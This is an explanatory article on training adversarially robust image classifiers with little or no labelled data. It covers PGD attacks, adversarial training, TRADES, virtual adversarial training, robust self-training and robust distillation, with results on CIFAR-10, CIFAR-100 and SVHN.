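# Training adversarially robust models without true labels

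## What adversarial robustness is and why it takes so much data

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Ordinary training doesn't produce it. An image classifier that gets almost every picture in a test set right can get nearly all of them wrong after changes a person would barely notice. The standard remedy, adversarial training, trains the model on images altered to fool it as it learns. This works only in part, because the resulting models resist attack far better on the images they trained on than on new ones. The obvious solution is more training data, but human labels are expensive, and since 2019 researchers have studied how much of the extra data can be unlabeled.

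### Logits, probabilities and losses

An image classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ, nowadays the weights of a neural network. It takes an image x, which to a computer is a long list of brightness values, and puts out one number per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

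$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts cat, the class with the highest probability.

Training needs a number for how bad an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $p_y$ is the probability the model gives it. If the picture shows a cat, the loss here is 0.41. If it shows a frog, the loss is 2.41. Computing the loss requires knowing $y$, which is why training needs labels.

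The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same classes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. (Cross-entropy is the special case in which p puts all its weight on the true class.) Suppose a small change to the picture swaps the first two logits, so that the answer flips from cat to dog. The divergence between the outputs before and after is about 0.42, whatever the picture really shows. So we can use the KL divergence between two of a model's outputs to detect instability without a label.

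### How small is small

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) give the example of a photograph of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner after faint noise is added.

Researchers make "slightly" exact by fixing a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make under a chosen measure of distance. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change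 by its largest single entry. The attacker may therefore change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

(The other common measure, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary Euclidean length, and under it an attacker can spend most of the budget on a few pixels. Neither measure covers everything a person would call a small change. Turning a picture by a few degrees alters many pixels by a lot.)

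The linear case, covered in lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, helps explain how changes of only 8 levels can be enough. A linear model's output is $w^\top x$. An attacker who shifts each input value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the output by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the model has 3,072 weights of about the same size, the effects of all 3,072 shifts add up. With random noise of the same strength, most of the effects cancel, typically leaving the equivalent of about 55 shifts (the square root of 3,072). This fits the observation that random noise rarely fools a classifier while a calculated perturbation often does. Deep networks aren't linear, but many are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that small effects add up in them in the same way.

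### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network the attacker has to search for a good perturbation. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes that the attacker knows the network's parameters. It goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each colour value some amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the *image*. For each colour value, its sign tells whether raising that value a little would raise or lower the loss. The network's weights stay fixed.
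3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside 0–255 goes back into range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the clipping and L for the loss:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y) \right)$$

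With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might move the earlier red value of 120 to 125. If the gradient stays positive, the next step moves it to 127 and the one after to 129, which is clipped to 128. It stays there until the gradient's sign flips. The formula includes the true class y, so the attack in its usual form needs the label, as the training does.

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε. That works well only if the slope of the loss at the starting point is a good guide to how the loss changes across the whole neighbourhood.

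PGD finds a point with high loss, though not necessarily the highest, and experiments suggest that it comes close. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated worse point could still exist, and researchers now usually compare models under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

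### Training against the attack

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Nothing in that objective mentions an attacker, so there is little reason to expect the result to withstand one. Mądry's group put the attacker into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even under that perturbation. In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two. Each iteration draws a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each image against the current model, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies taking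 the gradient at the worst-case perturbation as if that perturbation were fixed. Its assumptions don't strictly hold for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD requires ten extra gradient computations before each weight update. It also requires a large network, because small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same class. FGSM takes less computation, but it can't replace PGD at large perturbation budgets, because the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and remains defenceless against PGD.

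Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still build on adversarial training, with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They note that all the competitive entries on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, depend on adversarial training.

### The gap between old images and new ones

In the 2017 work, adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, both at a budget of 8/255.

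*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model's robust accuracy was near 100% on its own 50,000 training images. The method worked on those images but failed to generalise. Of every 100 test images, the model misclassified about 13 before any attack and another 41 or so only after an attack altered them. It had mostly learned to recognise the ten classes, but not to keep its predictions stable when new images were perturbed.

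Training for longer makes this worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect robust overfitting. After a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training images but raises it on test images. Ordinary deep networks seldom behave this way, and practitioners routinely train them for as long as they can. In a rerun of the 2017 experiment, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

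The same thing happened on other standard datasets. CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with 100 classes and only 500 training images per class. SVHN contains single digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 "extra" images for it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which researchers in this field usually feed to the model at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values per image.

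| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

*Robust test accuracy under PGD, from the error rates of Rice and colleagues.*

A simple fix is to stop training early and keep the best version of the model. (The "best" column slightly overstates the benefit, because that version is chosen by its score on the test images.) Early stopping improved robustness as much as nearly all the refinements of adversarial training that researchers had published by then. Regularisation and data augmentation, such as blanking out patches of an image, did no better. The one partial exception was adding unlabelled images. The results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, but the best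 of them beat early stopping alone. Even the early-stopped model fails on 43 of every 100 attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

Cleverer training on the same 50,000 images gains little, perhaps because 50,000 images are too few. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had argued this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proving that in a simple statistical model, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. The size of the gap depends on the data, though. On MNIST, handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, they got about 90% robust accuracy and only a small drop from training to test images.

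More data does not necessarily help in every sense, either. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in some simple models, extra data can widen the gap in test error between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. This gap is different from the one between performance on training and test images, and it can grow even while both models improve. Still, the result is a reason to measure the effect of extra data instead of assuming it.

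### Why the labels are the costly part

Unlabelled images are nearly free to collect. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, whose makers gathered it by running web searches for about 75,000 words, with no human filtering. To turn a small part of that collection into CIFAR-10, people had to decide which of ten classes each picture belonged to and throw out line drawings and pictures with more than one object. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can scrape images off the web, but labelling them requires hiring people. They expect this difference to matter most in fields like medicine, where labelling is particularly expensive.

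In semi-supervised learning, the learner gets a set of labelled examples, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and a second, usually much larger set of inputs with no labels. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* that unlabelled inputs are useless for classification unless one assumes something about how inputs and labels are related, and that a wrong assumption can make the classifier worse.

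Most work in that branch aims at clean accuracy when labels are scarce. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) explain why robustness is a different problem. CIFAR-10 already has enough labels to train an accurate classifier, but the classifier's predictions are not stable around new images. They argue that learning to be stable "should not inherently require labels". If a model calls a picture a cat, then calls it a dog after a change of 8 brightness levels, we know that at least one answer is wrong even if we don't know which animal it is.

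Within a few weeks in May and June 2019, four groups independently asked whether the extra data for robust training had to be labelled. They were Najafi's group, Carmon's group, Uesato's group at DeepMind, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. All four assumed that robust training was short of data, but they used different mathematics and algorithms.

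## Choosing a training loss that uses no label

Ordinary adversarial training needs the true class y. To use unlabelled images, researchers split the error under attack into two parts and train separately on the part that needs almost no knowledge of y.

### Splitting the error

Take an image x with true class y, and write f(x) for the class the model predicts. The attacker wins if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within the budget. This happens if the model gets the unaltered image wrong, since the attacker can then leave it alone. It also happens if the model gets the unaltered image right but some x′ changes the prediction. No image fits both descriptions, so the two shares add up exactly:

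$$\Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \neq y] = \Pr[f(x) \neq y] + \Pr[f(x) = y \text{ and } \exists x' : f(x') \neq f(x)]$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the first share the natural error and the second the boundary error, because its images lie within ε of a decision boundary. The boundary error mentions y only to leave out images that the model had wrong from the start. Counting those as well can only make the term larger, and the label disappears:

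$$\Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \neq y] \le \Pr[f(x) \neq y] + \Pr[\exists x' : f(x') \neq f(x)]$$

The last term is the share of images whose predicted class changes under some perturbation within the budget. It can be estimated from only images and the model, by attacking the model's own predictions and counting how often they change.

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group has 54% error under attack, of which 13 points are natural error and 41 are boundary error. So about three quarters of its errors under attack come from instability, which unlabelled images can help reduce. The label-free version of boundary error is between 41 and 54 points, depending on how many of the images misclassified without an attack are also unstable.

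### From counting flips to a loss

Nobody can train on the count directly. A tiny change to a weight usually flips no predictions at all, so the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth loss and proved how much error the replacement can hide, for problems with two classes. In that case the model outputs a single score s(x), positive for one class and negative for the other, and the product s(x)s(x′) is negative exactly when the prediction flips. Under the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), each flip then costs at least 1. This gives an upper bound, for any λ > 0:

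$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \left( R_\phi - R^*_\phi \right) + \mathbb{E} \max_{x'} \phi\!\left( \frac{s(x)\,s(x')}{\lambda} \right)$$

The left side is the gap between the model's robust error and the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The bracket on the right is the gap between the model's hinge loss on unaltered images and the lowest possible hinge loss. Computing the bracket requires labels, but computing the last term does not. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this form holds for every data distribution. In a test on handwritten ones and threes, the two sides came within 0.007 of each other.

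For more than two classes they kept the idea but not the theorem. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \big)$$

where β, which stands for 1/λ, sets the price of instability. In ordinary adversarial training the label meets the perturbed image. In TRADES it meets only the unaltered one, and the perturbed image has to agree with whatever the model gives for the original.

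Raising the weight β lowers the boundary error but increases the natural error. In CIFAR-10 runs with a small residual network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 cut the boundary error from about 65 points to 31, while the natural error rose from 9 points to 18. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, against 47.0% for the 2017 network under a comparable attack. Not all of that lead comes from the loss, since ordinary adversarial training reached 52.9% when Uesato and colleagues reran it with changes that included the shorter TRADES training schedule.

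Zhang and colleagues noted that the second term could take unlabelled images, but their own experiments used labelled ones.

### Virtual adversarial training and online targets

The penalty is older than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it to improve clean accuracy when labels are scarce. Inputs that lie close together usually belong to the same class, so a model that gives them similar outputs tends to do better on new data. Smoothing a model with random noise leaves it sensitive in a few particular directions, and virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the worst of these:

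$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x + r) \big), \qquad r = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x + r) \big)$$

VAT is called "virtual" because it uses the model's current output for x in place of the true label, on the reasoning that the two will be close once the model has been trained on enough labelled examples. VAT averages this penalty over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled, and adds it to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones.

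Uesato and colleagues adopted the formula for their own method, unsupervised adversarial training with online targets (UAT-OT), where "online" means that the targets change as the model trains. They measured perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm and searched for them with ten steps of PGD. They used ordinary adversarial training on their labelled images.

The KL divergence is at its minimum when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero, and an attack that starts from the unaltered image never leaves it. TRADES therefore starts from a copy with a little random noise added. VAT uses the curvature of the divergence. It starts with a random direction and applies the power method, a standard way of finding the direction in which a function curves most. One round is enough for VAT, and the whole method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

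UAT-OT searches for an adversarial input by treating the model's most likely class for x as the true label and running a normal attack against it, instead of maximizing the divergence. Uesato and colleagues found that this worked better, and they suspected a second fault in attacking the divergence. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, and the random start raises it to 0.72. The divergence now grows fastest if the probability of "cat" keeps rising, so the attack makes the model more confident in "cat" instead of changing its prediction.

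| Loss | Penalty | Clean output frozen? | Search for x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | KL, clean output first | Yes | ℓ2, one round of the power method |
| TRADES | KL, clean output first | No | ℓ∞, ten PGD steps on the divergence |
| UAT-OT | KL, clean output first | Yes | ℓ∞, ten PGD steps against the predicted class |
| Squared logit distance | Sum of squared logit differences | Either | Any |

### Divergence or squared distance

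The squared distance in the last row is the simplest way to make two outputs agree. Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence that stronger attacks broke, added a distance of this kind to a labelled loss. Unlike the KL divergence, the squared distance between logits can change when the probabilities do not. In the earlier example, where the logits go from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0), the divergence is about 0.42 and the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Adding 5 to every perturbed logit gives (6, 7, 5). The softmax function ignores a constant added to all the logits, so the probabilities and the divergence stay the same, but the squared distance rises to 16 + 36 + 25 = 77.

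Squared distance can also be large when the prediction hardly moves. If the logits go from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0), the first class still has a probability of 0.99 and the divergence is only 0.013, but the squared distance is 25. Penalizing this change may be wasted effort because the prediction is almost the same, or it may be useful because the margin has halved and the divergence barely reflects that. *D2R* (2025) combines the two penalties for a related reason, using KL divergence to detect subtle changes in probability and squared error to measure the overall deviation.

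The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. In a two-class example where the clean output gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the perturbed output gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.64 with the clean output first and 1.61 with the perturbed output first. The second value is larger because the perturbed output gives 0.5 to a class that has a probability of only 0.01 in the clean output. If the clean output were the one at 0.5 and the perturbed output at 0.99, the two values would be swapped. Putting the clean output first therefore gives a smaller penalty than the reverse order when an attack makes a confident model unsure, and a larger penalty when it makes an unsure model confident.

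Papers differ on which output comes first in the divergence. Carmon and colleagues noticed that the TRADES paper puts the perturbed output first, while its code puts the clean output first. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also puts the perturbed output first. Zhang and colleagues state that either order is allowed.

*Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists three possible penalties that don't require choosing a direction for KL: squared distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the average of KL in both directions. It applies them to two perturbed copies of the same image, one with higher cross-entropy and one with lower. Choosing these copies requires the label, although computing the penalty does not. *RegMix* (2025) replaces squared distance with two KL terms of unequal weight.

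### Which output moves

VAT and UAT-OT compute the clean output with parameters $\hat\theta$, a copy of the current θ that training treats as a constant. This stop-gradient means that an update reduces the penalty by moving the perturbed output towards the clean one. Without it, an update could also move the clean output towards the perturbed one.

The gradients show how much each end moves. Write z and p for the clean logits and probabilities, and z′ and q for the perturbed ones. Differentiating the clean-first divergence gives

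$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z'_i} = q_i - p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j p_i p_j \big[ (z_i - z_j) - (z'_i - z'_j) \big]$$

With logits for cat, dog and frog of (2, 1, 0) on the clean image and (1, 2, 0) on the perturbed one, the gradient on the perturbed side is (−0.42, 0.42, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the perturbed image's cat score and lowers its dog score. The gradient on the clean side is (0.39, −0.35, −0.04), so training also lowers the clean image's cat score and raises its dog score. If the picture shows a cat, nearly half of the correction makes a correct prediction worse. If it shows a dog, that half is the useful one. The loss contains no information that distinguishes the two cases. The stop-gradient removes the clean-side correction, so the clean output always serves as the target, whether or not it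 is right.

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) named these two halves in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* and proved that training on the KL divergence is equivalent to training on a cross-entropy loss with soft labels plus a weighted squared error. The first gradient above is the cross-entropy part, with p as the soft label. The second is the squared-error part. It compares the gaps between logits, each weighted by $p_i p_j$, so adding 5 to every logit makes no difference.

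A stop-gradient on the clean output therefore deletes the squared-error half. Cui and colleagues treated this as a defect and changed the loss so that the squared error has an effect whichever output is frozen. Their second change adds information averaged over each class. This requires knowing or guessing each image's class, so the improved loss is no longer free of labels. The code page, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss*, reports a record for robustness under AutoAttack as of May 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still uses the loss to fine-tune models, taking ten gradient steps to find each perturbation.

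### A perfect score for a useless model

A network that gives every image the same output makes every penalty in this section zero, including the KL divergence and the squared distance, because its clean and perturbed outputs always agree. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, this network is right 10% of the time, with or without an attacker.

If an accurate, robust classifier's outputs for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the consistency loss doesn't change, but the model now misclassifies every cat and dog it used to recognise. Matching a model's outputs to each other can be enough to make it stable, but making it correct requires information about the classes from another source.

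Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem in which a constant classifier has a lower robust error than the best ordinary classifier. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between stripes of width ε. The best ordinary classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%, all of it natural error. As β grows, TRADES tends towards that classifier. The problem is artificial, since inputs of different classes lie within the budget of each other, but it shows that the penalty alone favours a constant classifier.

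This collapse can happen in real training. When Uesato and colleagues trained on unlabelled images without pseudo-labels to fix the targets or a stop-gradient, the model learned to give every class equal probability on those images. Its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. On labelled images, training worked with or without the stop-gradient.

Carmon and colleagues did not see the collapse that Uesato and colleagues reported. Their version of VAT let gradients through both outputs and still reached 81.5% clean accuracy on a small network, and adding the stop-gradient did not change the final result. The results probably differ because Carmon and colleagues used more labels. Half of each of their training batches was labelled, compared with only about 14 images in a batch of 128 in the largest CIFAR-10 experiment of Uesato and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues also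 warn that they had not examined the collapse carefully and that it might be specific to their set-up.

Carmon and colleagues also tried to stop the network from spreading its predictions evenly across classes by adding a term that penalises uncertain predictions on unlabelled images. As they raised the term's weight from 0 to 3, clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 19.1% and robust accuracy from 53.6% to 15.4%, possibly because the term rules out only one kind of constant output. A network that answers "cat" with complete certainty for every image still satisfies both penalties.

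### Taking the labels away

To test how well a label-free loss works, Uesato and colleagues removed most of the labels from ordinary labelled datasets. They set aside 10,000 training images for tuning. From the rest, they kept labels for 4,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, then added up to 32,000 and 60,000 unlabelled images, respectively. Because they still had the removed labels, they could also train a model on all of them and measure how much the missing labels would have helped.

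| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlabelled images | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Budget (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 2.55/255 |
| Robust accuracy, labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With adapted VAT | 39.0% | 81.3% |
| With UAT-OT | 45.4% | 82.9% |
| With all labels restored | 55.5% | 86.2% |

*Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. The VAT and UAT-OT rows follow from the gains that Uesato and colleagues report.*

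UAT-OT gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN over training without the unlabelled images, which is 56% and 84% of the gain from using the same images with their labels. Versions with pseudo-labels fixed in advance did even better on CIFAR-10. The unlabelled images were unusually good because people had already picked them to fit the classes.

VAT and UAT-OT use the same penalty, so comparing them mostly tests how they search for the worst perturbation. Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT to the ℓ∞ norm using a single FGSM step, while UAT-OT used ten PGD steps. VAT scored 6.4 points lower than UAT-OT on CIFAR-10 but only 1.6 points lower on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues conclude that training for robustness requires a stronger attack than training for clean accuracy. The gap may be smaller on SVHN because its perturbation budget is less than a third as large. Over such a short distance,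 a single step better approximates the worst perturbation.

### Where the consistency loss falls short

Carmon and colleagues tested a similar loss under more realistic conditions, and it did much worse. They kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from the web. They adapted VAT by applying the TRADES penalty directly to the unlabelled images, and compared it with robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier first assigns pseudo-labels to those images. Self-training scored 3 to 6 points higher across their experiments. It reached 62.5% robust accuracy, while the adapted VAT reached 56.5%, barely more than the 55.4% of the published TRADES model, which used no extra images.

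Splitting the error shows where the difference lies.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 15.1 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
| Adapted VAT, 500,000 extra | 16.8 | 26.7 | 43.5 |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra | 10.3 | 27.2 | 37.5 |

*Percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, calculated from the accuracies of Carmon and colleagues.*

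The adapted VAT was about as stable as the self-trained model. Its boundary error was slightly lower, but this slightly overstates its stability, because a model that classifies fewer images correctly has fewer correct answers for attacks to change. Attacks changed 32% of its correct answers, against 30% for self-training. The consistency loss worked as designed, but the whole six-point gap is in the natural error, meaning that the model misclassified more unaltered images than the TRADES model did.

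Carmon and colleagues offer two explanations, and both fit this pattern. Their pseudo-labels came from a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, so they were a good direct signal of the right class, and fixing them in advance preserved that signal. The model trained with the adapted VAT had only its own predictions to learn from. A robustly trained model never becomes very accurate on clean images (this one reached only 83%), so it can't improve itself by learning from its own predictions.

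This also helps explain why the two sets of results differ. A robust model trained with 4,000 labelled images has so few examples that applying a stability penalty to 32,000 more images makes a large difference. With 50,000 labelled images, much of the remaining benefit seems to come from better classification, which the penalty does not improve.

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels*, Wu, Vazelhes and Gu (2023) tried to get class information from unlabelled data without guessing its labels. They argue that estimated labels inevitably bias the trained model. Their method works with two classes and maximises the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It treats every unlabelled example as both positive and negative.

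When there is no attacker, training can raise the AUC without anyone having to decide which unlabelled examples are positive. Let A be the AUC and π the unknown share of positives among the unlabelled examples. A labelled positive outscores a random unlabelled example with probability π/2 + (1 − π)A, since it has even odds against another positive. A random unlabelled example outscores a labelled negative with probability πA + (1 − π)/2. These probabilities add up to A + ½ whatever π is, so raising their sum raises the AUC.

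Wu and colleagues add an attacker to this objective and report better robustness against several attacks, for both neural networks and kernel support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The method still needs some labelled examples of each class, because it compares the unlabelled examples with them.

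## Matching the outputs of a second network

A second network can supply the class information that a consistency loss lacks. Knowledge distillation, developed to compress large networks into small ones, trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for frog, the student's loss uses those three numbers, called a soft label, in place of the true class. A student that gave every image the same output would now have a high loss, because the teacher's outputs vary from image to image.

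The student can be trained without true labels, but distillation still depends on them because the teacher was trained on them, whether by ordinary training, adversarial training or TRADES. Most of the experiments below train the student on the usual CIFAR images, so they test whether soft labels work better than true ones, not how much extra unlabelled images help.

### An accurate teacher that isn't robust

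An ordinary classifier fails under attack, but it can still be a useful teacher if it only ever processes unaltered images. In learnable boundary guided adversarial training, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, feed the student the perturbed image x′ and use the teacher's logits for the original image x as the target:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big( z_S(x'),\, z_T(x) \big)$$

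Here MSE is the mean squared difference, and $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the logits of the student and teacher. The attacker can move x′ anywhere within the budget, but the target stays fixed. A student that always matches the target is stable around x, and is correct whenever the teacher is correct about x.

The frozen teacher's class boundaries may be hard to reproduce robustly, so the full method trains both networks together from scratch and adds a cross-entropy loss for the teacher. Minimizing the squared difference then updates both networks, which moves the teacher towards outputs that a robust student can match. The teacher's cross-entropy loss uses true labels and should keep the two networks from collapsing to a constant output. The PGD attack on the student also uses true labels, but the student's loss does not.

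On CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial training reached 60.9% clean accuracy and 27.5% robust accuracy under PGD. A frozen teacher raised these to 67.7% and 30.2%, and a jointly trained one to 66.3% and 34.3%. The frozen teacher was an ensemble of two networks and the jointly trained one was a single ResNet-18, so joint training isn't the only difference. When robustness was measured with AutoAttack, most of the benefit was in clean accuracy. One version of the method beat TRADES by 13.5 points on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, but by only 0.2 points on attacked ones.

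Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, a paper from the ESANN 2024 conference, took the labels out of the attack as well. Their teacher is a frozen ordinary network with the same architecture as the student, and their loss has three terms:

$$\beta\big[\, \mathrm{MSE}(z_S(x), z_T(x)) + \mathrm{MSE}(z_S(x'), z_T(x)) \,\big] + \mathrm{MSE}(z_S(x), z_S(x'))$$

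The first term trains the student to classify unaltered images as the teacher does. The second trains it to give the same answer on perturbed images. The third is a consistency loss between the student's two outputs, and the attack searches for the x′ that maximizes this term.

The terms overlap, and a little algebra separates them. For a single logit, let m be the student's average distance from the teacher over the two images, and d the gap between the student's clean and perturbed outputs. The loss is then

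$$2\beta m^2 + \left(1 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\right) d^2$$

At the recommended β = 0.2, this is 0.4m² + 1.1d², so instability is penalized nearly three times as heavily as an equal disagreement with the teacher. Without the third term, the weight on d² would be only 0.1. With β = 0, the teacher has no effect, and a constant network again minimizes the loss.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this loss gave 86.3% clean accuracy and 50.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.1% and 50.3% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it gave 62.3% and 24.2%, compared with 57.2% and 23.8%. Accuracy also varied less from class to class. Again, the gain is mainly in clean accuracy. It's hard to say how much of it comes from dropping the labels, because Al-Najjar and colleagues did not test the same loss with labels added.

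### A robust teacher

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used a teacher that was itself robust. Writing S and T for the two networks' output probabilities, and leaving out a temperature constant that flattens them, the loss of adversarially robust distillation (ARD) is

$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), y\big)$$

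where CE is the cross-entropy loss. They usually set α to 1, which removes the label from the loss but not from the attack.

The student was MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones. With ordinary adversarial training, it reached 46.9% robust accuracy under PGD. Distillation from a large TRADES teacher, which scored 56.6%, raised this to 50.4%. A much weaker ResNet-18 teacher raised it to 50.2%, well above the teacher's own 44.5%. Distilling that ResNet-18 into a fresh copy of the same architecture gave 51.2%. The gain therefore doesn't come only from having a stronger teacher, and part of it probably comes from soft labels being better targets.

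*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) removed the remaining labels. Its method, RSLAD, trains the student to match the teacher on both the clean and the perturbed image. The attack maximises the student's divergence from the teacher's output instead of the loss on the true class. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.2% for both TRADES and ARD, and 53.1% for the teacher.

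They then swapped in other soft labels, which showed that softness alone is not enough. Label smoothing, which spreads a fixed share of the true class's probability over the other classes, gave 47.9%, and outputs from an ordinary teacher gave 42.9%.

The last figure seems to conflict with the 50.6% that Al-Najjar's group got from an ordinary teacher. Using squared logit distance instead of KL divergence explains only about one percentage point of the difference, since their KL version still reached 49.5%. The rest may come from their third term, which RSLAD lacks and which makes the student stable regardless of the teacher's outputs. The training schedules also differed.

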